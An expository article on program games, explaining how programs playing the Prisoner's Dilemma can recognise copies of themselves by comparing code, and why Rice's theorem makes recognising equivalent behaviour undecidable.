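# Can a program tell what kind of program it is playing against? Undecidability and the recognition of opponents

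## What does it mean for one program to recognise another?

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's code before producing a move. Game theorists took up such games in the 1980s, mainly to find out whether players who can inspect each other's way of deciding might cooperate where ordinary theory predicts they won't. The subject lies between game theory and computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems algorithms can solve. Its central question is how much one program can work out about another from the code alone. A program can recognise an exact copy of itself, and even an infinite family of near-copies, but no program can determine for every opponent whether the opponent behaves the same way as the program itself.

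### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the work concerns one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs below come from Mikio Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
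| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the row player one unit more in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for the column player. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

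Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces an opposing argument, for cooperation, to Anatol Rapoport in 1966. If both players are fully rational and in the same situation, they will reach the same decision, just as two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer. Only the outcomes 3, 3 and 1, 1 are then possible, and a player who sees this should cooperate. Howard calls the argument unusual and does not enter the debate it raises over free will and backward causation. Instead, he replaces the people with programs, so that "the other player is very similar to me" becomes a checkable statement about two pieces of code.

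### The program game

In the program version, one player submits a program p and the other a program q, instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program runs with the other's text as its input, and its output is its player's move. The table then gives the payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) still uses essentially this definition.

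The dominance argument does not apply here, because it assumes that the opponent's move stays fixed when one's own move changes. A player who submits a different program changes what the opponent's program reads, and so may change the opponent's move. For example, a program that always defects earns 1 against an opponent that cooperates only with certain texts, while some other program might have earned 3.

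Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, quote the 1987 passage in which Binmore imagines machines exchanging these numbers before play. They add that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. A player can read the number on the other's forehead but not the one on its own. Likewise, in Nakayama's set-up no program receives its own code as a separate input. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives each program its own code but notes that the same results can be obtained without doing so. The recursion theorem, stated below, explains why.

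A program may also run forever without producing a move. Howard handles this by imposing a time limit. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action, which counts as the move whenever the program fails to produce a legitimate one. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all halt against one another. This restriction is convenient, but it excludes many possible opponents before play begins, and much of the difficulty in recognising opponents comes from programs that do not halt.

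### Why the players have to be programs

Restricting players to computer programs may seem arbitrary. Why not let each player adopt any rule for responding to the other's rule?

In *Observable Strategies*, Wärneryd (2009) shows that no such game exists. He starts with two dispositions considered by the philosopher David Gauthier, one that cooperates with its own kind and defects otherwise, and one that always defects. A rule can assign C or D to each disposition, which makes four possible rules, so the list should have had four entries. But there are sixteen possible rules for responding to four dispositions, so the list is again too short.

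The general proof is a diagonal argument of the kind Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there were a set S containing every rule that assigns a move, C or D, to each rule in S. Write s(t) for the move that rule s makes against rule t. Define a new rule s′ that, against each rule s in S, plays the opposite of s(s), the move s makes against itself. Since s′ assigns a move to every member of S, it should be in S. But it differs from every s in S in its response to s. So s′ is not in S, and no set S can contain all such rules.

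Wärneryd's remedy is to let each player observe only a broad class to which the other's rule belongs. Program games instead restrict the rules to those that a program can carry out. Programs are finite texts, one can list them all, and each can take any other as input.

A programmer can still write the diagonal rule under this restriction. The program reads the opponent's text, runs the opponent on that same text, and outputs the opposite move. When it plays a copy of itself, it starts running itself on its own text, and that run starts another, without end. It never outputs a move, so there is no contradiction. Restricting the players to programs therefore avoids the contradiction, but some programs fail to halt on some opponents, and no one can remove all of these without also removing programs that do halt.

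### Text, behaviour and what a program can decide

The argument from here on needs a few exact terms.

The *index* of a program is a number that encodes its text. Any coding will do if a machine can turn the text into a number and the number back into text. One crude way is to treat the characters as digits in base 256, as computers in effect already do. The letters in "if" have character codes 105 and 102, so "if" becomes 105 × 256 + 102 = 26,982. With this coding, "the program with index x" picks out one text, and one program can take another as input.

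The *behaviour* of a program is the function it computes, that is, its answer, or its failure to answer, on every input. The behaviour of program x is usually written φₓ, so φₓ(y) is what x outputs on input y. Many program texts can share the same behaviour. Suppose one program outputs D at once, and another adds 1 to a number, subtracts it again and then outputs D. The two have different indices but give the same output on every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses this kind of padding to show that every computable function has infinitely many indices.

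A *total* program gives an answer on every input. "Output D" is total. Another program reads a number y, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is y, and then outputs C. It stops at 3 on input 9 but searches for ever on input 10, so it is not total.

A set is *decidable* if some program always halts and correctly says whether a given number is a member. The set of square numbers is decidable because the program just described can be changed to stop and answer no once the squares exceed y. The set of programs shorter than a thousand characters is decidable too. A set is *semi-decidable* if some program halts with yes on exactly the members, and may run for ever on other numbers. The standard example is the set K of all programs that halt when they read their own index. To confirm that x is in K, we run program x on input x and wait. If it halts, x is in K. If it has not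 halted after a billion steps, we still don't know whether it will.

Could a cleverer method decide K, as a cleverer method decides the squares? Alan Turing's work of the 1930s on what is now called the halting problem shows that none can, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a program H always halts and correctly answers whether x halts on input x. Use H to build another program, G:

1. Read x, and run H on x.
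2. If H answers "halts", loop for ever.
3. If H answers "does not halt", stop.

G is a program, so it has an index g. If G halts on g, then H must have output "does not halt", which is wrong. If G does not halt on g, then H must have output "halts", which is also wrong. So no such H exists, and K is undecidable. The wider question of whether x halts on y is also undecidable, because a program that decided it would also decide K.

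The complement of K is not even semi-decidable. If a procedure could confirm non-membership for every program outside K, we could alternate its steps with those of the procedure that confirms membership. One of the two would eventually halt, which would decide K, but K is undecidable.

In these terms, a program recognises a set of opponents if it cooperates with every member and defects against everything else. Nakayama points out in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that such a program has to be total, since it must have a response to any number. A program can therefore recognise only decidable sets. Conversely, replacing "yes" with C and "no" with D turns a program that decides a set into one that recognises it.

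### Programs that use their own text

The converse does not fully settle the question, because in the cases of interest the set of programs to be recognised depends on the recogniser itself. For example, it may be the set of programs identical to the recogniser, or related to it. The programmer has to specify this set before the recogniser exists, and the recogniser does not receive its own index as input.

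Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, removes this obstacle. Take any computable function f(x, y) of two inputs. The theorem guarantees an index e such that, for every y,

φₑ(y) ≃ f(e, y),

where ≃ means that the two sides have the same value or are both undefined. In words, one may write a program as though its own index were available as a constant, and some program will do exactly what that description requires.

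The simplest application is a program that prints its own text. Let f(x, y) = x, the function that ignores y and returns x. The theorem then supplies an e with φₑ(y) = e for every y, which is a program whose output is always its own index. There is nothing mystical in this, and the trick works in English too:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

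Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. The instruction quotes only one part of itself and uses that part twice, once as a command and once as the text that the command acts on. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine.

A second application concerns Rubinstein's question of whether a program could determine, for every opponent, whether that opponent will halt when it plays against the program. Suppose P is such a predictor. By the recursion theorem, there is a program M that reads an opponent's text and runs that opponent on M's own text. M then loops if the opponent forecasts "M halts", and halts if the opponent forecasts "M does not halt". Against P, M halts exactly when P forecasts that it will not, so P cannot exist. Referring to its own text can therefore help a program defeat prediction as well as identify itself.

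### Three meanings of "like me"

Rubinstein compares three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not an algorithm, and it does not determine a move when both players adopt it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires the player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend on the player's own action. Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in the third, "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me." But when the players are programs, "like me" can mean at least three things: the opponent has the same text, has the same behaviour, or makes the same move in this game.

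If two programs have the same text, they are also the same in the other two senses. Each copy is shown the other's text, which is identical to its own, so both read the same input and do the same thing. This is Rapoport's case of the two students who are given the same sum.

Two programs with the same behaviour can make different moves when they play each other. Suppose a program E cooperates if its opponent's text has an even number of characters and defects if the number is odd, and suppose E's own text has an even number. Let F be E with one extra space at the end, which has no effect when the program runs. E and F have the same behaviour, since they produce the same output on any given input. But in a match against each other they get different inputs. E reads F's text, which has an odd number of characters, and defects. F reads E's text, which has an even number, and cooperates. E gets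 4 and F gets 0.

Two programs can also make the same move against each other without having the same behaviour. If a program that always defects is written with an odd number of characters, it and E will defect against each other, but they would make different moves against many other opponents.

The three questions also differ in how far a program can answer them. Sameness of text is decidable, because a program can compare two finite texts character by character. A self-recogniser is a program that cooperates on this test alone. The test is so strict that, as Howard observes, inserting a few spaces into such a program produces a new type, and the new program and the original will defect against each other. A test for sameness of behaviour would ignore the extra spaces, but behaviour covers infinitely many inputs, and Rice's theorem, a general result about properties of behaviour, rules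 out any program that decides sameness of behaviour for every opponent.

The third question concerns only one match, so a program can try to predict the opponent's move by running the opponent on the program's own text. This works if the opponent outputs its move without simulating anything. If the opponent uses the same method, however, each program waits for the other to finish and, as Howard noted, both run forever. Whether a program can predict the move therefore depends on the opponent and the method. By contrast, a program can always recognise another by its text, but no program can recognise behaviour correctly for every opponent.

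## How can a program recognise an exact copy of itself?

A self-recogniser has to compare its opponent's text with its own, but it receives only its opponent's text. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. In a paper in *Theory and Decision*, Howard avoids this regress by storing only half of the program's text inside it and using that half twice.

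### Howard's algorithm

Howard first writes the algorithm in English. It consists of a few sentences of instructions, followed by the same sentences in quotation marks. If we call the instructions A, the whole algorithm has the form A"A". Anyone who applies it to a candidate text does the following:

1. Check that the candidate begins with the text inside the quotation marks, which is A.
2. Check that the rest of the candidate is that same text with quotation marks around it.
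3. If both checks succeed, declare that the candidate is the same algorithm. Otherwise declare that it is a different one.

The only text that consists of A followed by A in quotation marks is the algorithm itself. The quotation doesn't need to contain another quotation, because A refers to the quoted text without reproducing it. The self-printing instruction in the previous section uses the same trick, but prints instead of comparing.

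Howard's appendix implements this as a 37-line BASIC program. The first 18 lines are instructions. The next 18 are DATA lines, which BASIC stores without executing, and they contain the text of the first 18. The last line is END. The program compares its stored lines with the opponent's lines twice, first as they are stored and then with the word DATA added in front of each. At the first mismatch, it prints "Different Program" and stops.

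In modern pseudocode, a self-recogniser is one line: if the opponent's text equals my text, output C, otherwise output D. The difficulty is all in "my text". The course notes in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* include a two-line quine in Python, and replacing its print command with a comparison gives a self-recogniser of the same length:

```
s = 's = %r\nmove = "C" if opponent == s %% s else "D"'
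move = "C" if opponent == s % s else "D"
```

The game puts the opponent's text into `opponent` and reads the program's move from `move`. The first line stores a template called s. The expression `s % s` fills in the template with the template itself. Python replaces `%r` with a quoted version of s, and `%%` with a single `%`. The code `\n` stands for a line break. The result is an exact copy of the two lines above, so the second line compares the opponent's text with the text of the whole program.

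### Nakayama's proof

Nakayama proves that self-recognisers exist without writing one. Define a function of two numbers:

h(x, y) = C if x = y, and D if x ≠ y.

A program can always decide whether two numbers are equal, so h is computable and defined on every input. The recursion theorem then gives an index e such that φₑ(y) = h(e, y) for every y. By the definition of h, program e outputs C when y = e and D otherwise, so it is a self-recogniser. The proof uses no property of equality except that it is decidable.

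The theorem gives infinitely many such indices, and therefore infinitely many self-recognisers. Nakayama notes that none of them recognises any other. Swapping C and D in the definition gives a program that defects against its own copies and cooperates with everyone else. Nakayama calls such a player highly irrational, but the same theorem shows that it exists.

### Five defectors and five copies of MIRROR

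Howard calls the self-recognising player MIRROR and enters it in an imaginary tournament. The payoffs differ slightly from Nakayama's:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ten programs take part, five that always defect and five copies of MIRROR. Each plays the nine others once. A defector scores 1 in every game because all nine opponents defect against it. A MIRROR also scores 1 against each defector, but it scores 2 against each of the four other MIRRORs.

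| | Against its own type | Against the other type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 9 |
| **MIRROR** | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 13 |

With m MIRRORs and n defectors, each MIRROR scores 2(m − 1) + n and each defector scores m + n − 1. Each MIRROR therefore leads each defector by m − 1, so a single MIRROR among defectors ties with them. Howard's rules provide for several copies of each program. If every entrant wrote a different program, MIRROR would defect in every game and gain nothing from recognising itself.

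Programs in real tournaments have used other evidence about their opponents. In one of Robert Axelrod's tournaments, where each pair met repeatedly, a program by J. Graaskamp tried to identify its twin from the first 56 moves. Nauta and Hoekstra (1995), in *Effective Choice in the Single-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, let each pair meet only once but told players how their opponents had treated others. They found that cooperation was worthwhile when everyone knew the earlier results. Their players relied on reputation rather than program text, so the result supports cooperation in single games but does not test MIRROR.

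### Why two self-recognisers are in equilibrium

With Nakayama's payoffs, the pair (S, S) is a Nash equilibrium when S is a self-recogniser. If the row player submits S and the column player does too, both programs cooperate and the column player gets 3. If the column player submits any other text, S defects, and the column player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Submitting S is therefore the column player's only best reply, and the same holds for the row player.

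Nakayama adds S to the original game as a third strategy. The game is the same for both players, so the table below gives only one player's payoffs, with a row for each strategy that player might use:

| | Against C | Against D | Against S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **S** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The table has two equilibria, (D, D) and (S, S). S earns as much as D against C and D, and more against S, so a player has no reason to prefer D when both players are limited to the programs in the table. If players may submit any program, there can be a reason, because an opponent could cooperate only with one particular always-defecting text, which would earn 4 where S earns 1.

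Nakayama also shows that S is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the table. Roughly, this means that once a whole population uses S, a small group using something else does worse and dies out. Defection is not stable in this sense, because a few self-recognisers in a population of defectors lose nothing against the defectors and earn 3 when they meet each other. But S also resists other self-recognisers. A newcomer with a different text earns 1 against almost everyone, even if it would have worked just as well had it been there first.

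Howard compares MIRROR with what biologists call the green-beard effect, in which one gene produces both a visible label and kindness towards others who carry the label. A mutant with the label but without the kindness can exploit the rest. A program cannot pass as a copy of MIRROR and then defect in this way, because the label MIRROR checks is the entire program. An opponent that differs anywhere, including in the line that decides its move, fails the check. This assumes that the text on display is the program that actually runs.

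### McAfee, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz

Shortly before the paper was printed, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had already established this result independently. McAfee's unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, also applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rubinstein described self-recognising programs again in the 1998 book. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the current term, "program equilibrium", for a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

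Tennenholtz mentions "Howard and Danielson" only as writers on conditional moves, and refers the reader to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its article discusses both Nigel Howard, who studied strategies that respond to other strategies, and J. V. Howard, who wrote about MIRROR. Tennenholtz may well have meant Nigel Howard.

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In Tennenholtz's language the two submitted files have names, P1 and P2, so the self-recogniser is "if P1 = P2, cooperate; otherwise defect". This program needs no quine, because the computer gives each program access to both files. The language has no loops, so every program halts.

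The same comparison leads to a much more general result, which game theorists call a folk theorem because it describes all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, even when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 1 for both players, since each can punish the other by defecting. Tennenholtz proves that any payoffs the players can produce by their choices, including random ones, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as nobody gets less than their threat point.

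All players submit one text, which lists an agreed choice for each player and, for each player i, the choices by which the others would hold i to the threat point. When the program runs for player j, it does the following:

1. It compares each other player's text with its own.
2. If player i's text differs, it makes j's listed choice for punishing i, and stops.
3. If all the texts match, it makes j's agreed choice.

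A player who submits a different text therefore gets at most the threat point, and nobody gains by doing so. Suppose the players agree that the row player will cooperate and the column player will toss a fair coin between C and D. The row player expects (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and the column player (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. This is still an equilibrium, because the row player would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. Exact recognition can thus enforce unequal bargains as well as equal ones, and the theorem does not determine which text the players will choose.

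*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) points out that the proof depends on comparing the programs' texts. The programs in that paper simulate their opponents instead, and they achieve the full range of payoffs only if they share a source of randomness.

### Are two identical players one player?

Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so no real Prisoner's Dilemma takes place. The reply is that a program could compare only the subroutine used for this game. The players might then be very different in everything else and would be separate individuals, as twins are.

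Howard also distinguishes MIRROR's cooperation from cooperation between relatives. Relatives who share genes also share an interest, Howard argues, so we should add their payoffs together. With Howard's numbers, each then gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is better whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. Two MIRRORs, however, keep separate payoffs. Howard adds that one can alter the algorithm to produce two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. P and Q have different texts, so their cooperation cannot come from their being the same individual.

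Tennenholtz's folk theorem gives a further reason to count identical programs as two players. In the coin-tossing example, both players submit the same text, but each copy is also given the identity of the player it is acting for. One copy always cooperates, the other defects half the time, and they earn different amounts.

### The weakness of comparing texts

MIRROR's main weakness, as Howard noted, is that adding a few spaces makes a new type. The new program recognises its own copies only if the programmer adds the spaces to the stored copy too. Suppose someone adds a space at the end of the second line of the Python program above but doesn't change the template. The edited program still constructs the original text, so it still cooperates with the original. The original defects because the edited program's text differs from its own. With Nakayama's payoffs, the edited program gets 0 and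 the original gets 4. Two copies of the edited program defect against each other, since neither has the original text. Nakayama proves that every self-recogniser has such a counterpart, a different program with the same behaviour, which cooperates with the original even though the original defects against it, and defects against every other program.

Larger differences in form cause the same failure. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such agents, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that defect against each other. Renaming the variables also causes the failure, although it makes little difference to a reader who follows the logic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict from the code whether each of 239 strategies would keep cooperating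 with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in it with meaningless strings.

Oesterheld compares the self-recogniser with four programs that decide using proofs about the opponent or simulations of it. With suitable settings, any two of those four cooperate with each other. The self-recogniser defects against all of them, and they defect against it.

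The players therefore have to agree on an exact text in advance. If two players independently write different self-recognisers, both get 1, and either could get 3 by submitting the other's text instead. But if both switch at once, their texts still differ and they defect again. The equilibrium proof shows that neither player would gain by abandoning a shared text, but not how they would come to share one.

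One possible solution is to compare what the programs do. In *Program Equilibrium — A Program Reasoning Approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge describe a test under which a program cooperates if the two texts define the same strategy, even if they are written differently. They consider this test unrealistic for any real programming language, and turn to a simpler language in which programs can check limited facts about each other's moves.

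## Why can no program recognise everything that behaves as it does?

A program that compared behaviour instead of text would not share MIRROR's weakness. Suppose a program B cooperated with exactly those programs that behave as B does. If someone renamed B's variables or rearranged its steps, the new version would still give B's output on every input. It would therefore cooperate with the same programs as B, including B itself, and B would cooperate with it. Programmers who had never agreed on a text could each write their own version of B, and all the versions would cooperate with one another.

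No such program exists. The reason is a theorem from 1953 about every question one can ask about a program's behaviour.

### Rice's theorem

A *behavioural class* is a set of programs that, whenever it contains a program, also contains every other program with the same behaviour. The programs that cooperate with every opponent form a behavioural class, and so do the total programs. The programs shorter than a thousand characters do not, because adding enough spaces to a short program takes it out of the set without changing what it does.

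Rice's theorem is then:

> No behavioural class is decidable, except the empty class and the class of all programs.

A program that always answers no trivially decides the empty class, and one that always answers yes decides the class of all programs. For any other behavioural class, every program that tries to decide membership gives a wrong answer or fails to halt on some program.

The theorem comes from Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), which grouped programs by the set of outputs they produce over all inputs. This grouping is too coarse for the program game. A self-recogniser and a program that cooperates with texts of even length both output C on some inputs and D on others, so it puts them in the same group. The version above groups programs by the output they give for each input, and its proof is no harder.

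### The proof

The proof shows that any program that could decide such a class could also decide K, the undecidable set of programs that halt when given their own index as input.

Let A be a behavioural class that contains some programs but not all of them, and let N be a program that never halts on any input. Assume that N is outside A. (If N is inside, apply the argument to the programs outside A. Anything that decides A also decides those, with yes and no exchanged.) Pick any program P in A. Now, for any program x, write a program W that does the following with its input y:

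1. Run x on x, and discard the result.
2. Run P on y, and output whatever P outputs.

If x halts on x, W reaches step 2 on every input and gives the same output as P, so W is in A. If x does not halt on x, W never gets past step 1, so it behaves as N does and is outside A. W is therefore in A exactly when x is in K.

A machine can write W by copying the texts of x and P into a fixed frame, without running either. So a program that decided A could decide K by writing W and classifying it. Since K is undecidable, A is too.

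Rice's own proof instead shows that every nonempty semi-decidable class contains the programs that output every number. If a class were decidable, it and its complement would both be semi-decidable, so those programs would have to be in both.

### A recogniser that would solve the halting problem

Let S be a self-recogniser, and suppose that a program R cooperates with every program that behaves as S does and defects against all others. Take any program M that runs without input, and write this player:

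```
run(M)
move = "C" if opponent == text_of_S else "D"
```

Here `text_of_S` is a stored copy of S. The copy causes no regress, because this player is not S and doesn't need to contain its own text. If M halts, the player cooperates with S and defects against everything else, as S does. If M runs for ever, the player never makes a move. R would therefore cooperate with the player if M halts and defect if it doesn't, so anyone could tell from R's move whether M halts.

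Even a short M can make this very hard. Let M search for positive whole numbers with a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ and stop if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that there are none, so the player never moves and R has to defect. Suppose M searches instead for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions either, but Noam Elkies published one in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest, which has d = 422,481. The player therefore does eventually move, and it behaves exactly as S does, so R has to cooperate with it. To get this right, R would have to determine from the player's text alone that Euler's conjecture is false, and it would also have to decide correctly for every other M.

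### Why a program cannot recognise its own behaviour

For any program x, the programs that behave as x does form a behavioural class. This class contains x and excludes every program that behaves differently, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable. This holds even for the simplest players: no program can separate all the programs that always defect from all those that don't.

A program can recognise only decidable sets, so the program B imagined above cannot exist. The recursion theorem does not apply here, because no program can check in every case whether two programs behave alike. Nakayama could apply the theorem to equality of texts, which a program can always check.

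The recursion theorem does provide another way to prove the impossibility. Course notes from the University of Toronto use it to prove Rice's theorem, and the argument is easy to restate for players. Suppose again that R is meant to cooperate with exactly the programs that behave as S does. Write a program Z that first runs R on Z's own text and then acts as follows:

- If R outputs C, Z defects against every opponent.
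- If R outputs D, Z behaves as S does.

R is wrong about Z whether it cooperates or defects. If R cooperates with Z, then Z always defects, whereas S cooperates with its own copies. R has therefore accepted a program that behaves differently from S. If R defects against Z, it has rejected a program that behaves as S does.

For any proposed recogniser R, this argument produces a specific opponent Z that R classifies wrongly. If R compares its opponent's text with that of S, it defects against Z because the texts differ, even though Z behaves exactly as S does. Suppose instead that R runs its opponent on a thousand inputs, with a time limit for each, and defects if the time runs out. Z must simulate this whole test before it can move, so it exceeds the limit and R defects. Once the simulation finishes, Z behaves exactly as S does.

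Z always makes a move eventually, because R always halts. So the problem arises even with opponents that always move, and Rice proved that the theorem also holds for programs that always answer.

### Could a program at least confirm that the behaviour is the same?

A weaker test might be enough under Rubinstein's rule that a default action replaces a missing move. Suppose the default is D. A program could then run a test that halts if the opponent behaves as the program does, and otherwise runs for ever. The program would output C if the test halted, and the rules would supply D if it didn't. The set of programs that behave as this one does would then need to be only semi-decidable.

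But the set of programs that behave as x does is not semi-decidable either. To see this for a total program x, take any program M that runs without input, and write a player V that does the following when it reads an opponent's text:

1. Run M for as many steps as the text has characters.
2. If M has not halted by then, make the move that x would make against this opponent.
3. If M has halted, run for ever.

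If M never halts, V behaves exactly as x does. If M halts, say after a million steps, V makes x's moves against every opponent shorter than a million characters but never answers a longer one, so its behaviour differs from x's. A procedure that could always confirm that two programs behave the same could therefore always confirm that a program never halts. No procedure can do that, because the complement of K is not semi-decidable.

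The Rice–Shapiro theorem generalises this. If a behavioural class is semi-decidable, then each program in it belongs because of a finite number of its answers, and any other program that gives those answers belongs too. For example, the programs that cooperate with S form a semi-decidable class, since one answer is enough to show that a program belongs. The programs that cooperate with every opponent do not, because no finite number of answers guarantees that a program will cooperate with the next opponent. Rice described semi-decidable classes of this kind in the 1953 paper and conjectured that there were no others, and later work confirmed this.

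This theorem gives a short proof that, for a total program x, the class of programs that behave as x does is not semi-decidable. If it were, some finite set of x's answers would be enough to put any program that gives them in the class. But a program can give those answers and run forever on every other input. That program would be in the class, even though it is not total and so does not behave as x does.

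A program that relies on the default action isn't total, so it needs checking separately. If it answers infinitely many inputs, the same argument works. If it answers only finitely many, another program can give all the same answers plus one more. If the set were semi-decidable, that second program would have to be in it too, although it behaves differently. The set is therefore not semi-decidable for any x.

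Changing the default to C would not help, because the program would then have to confirm every difference in behaviour in order to defect. A version of the program that runs M before doing anything else differs from the original only if M never halts, and no procedure can always confirm that M never halts.

### Levine and Szentes on evolution and repeated play

The economists David Levine and Balázs Szentes brought this result into game theory. *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* (Levine and Szentes, 2006) shows that no algorithm can decide whether two Turing machines are functionally equivalent, which means that they have the same behaviour in the sense used above. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that Turing defined in the 1930s and that can carry out any algorithm. The result follows from Rice's theorem. If a program could compare any two machines, fixing the first as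 S would give the impossible recogniser R.

Levine and Szentes present the result as significant for the theories of evolution in games and of repeated play. Levine developed the evolutionary theory they cite with Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, Levine and Pesendorfer (2001) study a population whose members are matched at random to play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One player at a time reconsiders its strategy and usually switches to the best one already in use. Occasionally it copies another player regardless of how well that player is doing, and much more rarely it tries a strategy at random, perhaps one nobody is using.

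The main question in this model is which strategies do better than a rival when at least half the population uses them. Suppose players can tell with certainty whether an opponent uses the same strategy as they do, and one strategy cooperates with its own users and defects against everyone else. With Nakayama's payoffs, if half of a large population uses this strategy and the other half always defects, its users average (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the defectors get 1. Levine and Pesendorfer prove that with perfect identification the population cooperates fully in the long run, apart from brief conflicts in which users of rival strategies punish each other.

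Levine and Pesendorfer motivate their model by supposing that players can identify how an opponent will behave. They suggest that a player might watch the opponent in other matches, or notice a sign such as a blush. But no program can make this identification reliably if strategies can be any programs and using the same strategy means behaving the same way on every input.

The model's mathematics doesn't require a player to recognise every program that behaves as it does. The model has a finite number of strategies, and each player receives a signal that depends on both players' strategies. Two strategies can respond to signals in the same way and still count as different because they send different signals. A signal based on program text would therefore satisfy the assumption of perfect identification, and the long-run result would still hold. Levine and Szentes's result rules out only one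 interpretation of the signal, though it's probably the most natural one. If the signal is based on program text instead, two groups that follow the same rule written in different words would punish each other as strangers.

In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2012) conclude from Levine's earlier result with Szentes that recognition has to rest on a program's actual code and not on its function. To show that this is practical, they give a short program in the Windows command language that compares the two players' files, much as Tennenholtz's program does. For them, being the same means "using the same language written in exactly the same way."

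No program can make a best response to every opponent by reading the opponent's program. The game of matching pennies shows why. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players submitted programs that always made a best response, both would have to win, which is impossible.

In repeated play, a strategy gives a move for every possible history of earlier moves, so its behaviour covers infinitely many cases even against a single opponent. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A programmer could write a player that runs one step of some program M in each round, follows tit for tat until M halts, and then defects for ever. This player is equivalent to tit for tat exactly when M never halts. Even after a thousand rounds of perfect tit for tat, its opponent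 may be unable to predict the next move. This matters because the reason to cooperate in a repeated game is usually the effect on the opponent's later moves.

The difficulty depends on how powerful the strategies are. Much of the literature on repeated games uses finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite memory. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that some automaton can always play a best response to a given automaton, although perhaps no automaton can work out which one. A Turing machine always can. An analyst more powerful than the players can answer questions that the players cannot answer about one another.

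The equivalence problem also arises in the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. *Magic* (2019) describes how to build a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, from the game's cards and rules. Combined with Rice's theorem, this construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether two Magic strategies are equivalent.

### What a program can still find out

Rice's theorem applies to a test only if the test concerns behaviour alone, covers every possible program, and always gives a correct yes or no. If we drop any one of these conditions, useful tests exist.

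Questions about a program's text are outside the theorem, and so are some questions about how it runs. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College list two examples of structural questions: whether a Turing machine has more than 500 reachable states, and whether it ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape, the machine's memory, on a given input. An algorithm can answer the tape question, although it looks as hard as the halting problem. A machine that stays within 500 cells has only a finite number of possible configurations. If it runs for more steps than that without leaving those cells, it must have repeated a configuration, so it is in a loop and will never use more tape.

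A limit on the number of steps helps in the same way. A player can run its opponent for a million steps to find out whether the opponent would cooperate with it in that time. The opponents that pass this test do not form a behavioural class, because a slower program with the same behaviour might fail it. Block and Levine limit both the length of the programs and their running time, which leaves only finitely many programs. An observer with unlimited time could then determine whether two programs behave alike by running both on every permitted text. With 50 symbols and a maximum of 100 characters, however, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts to try.

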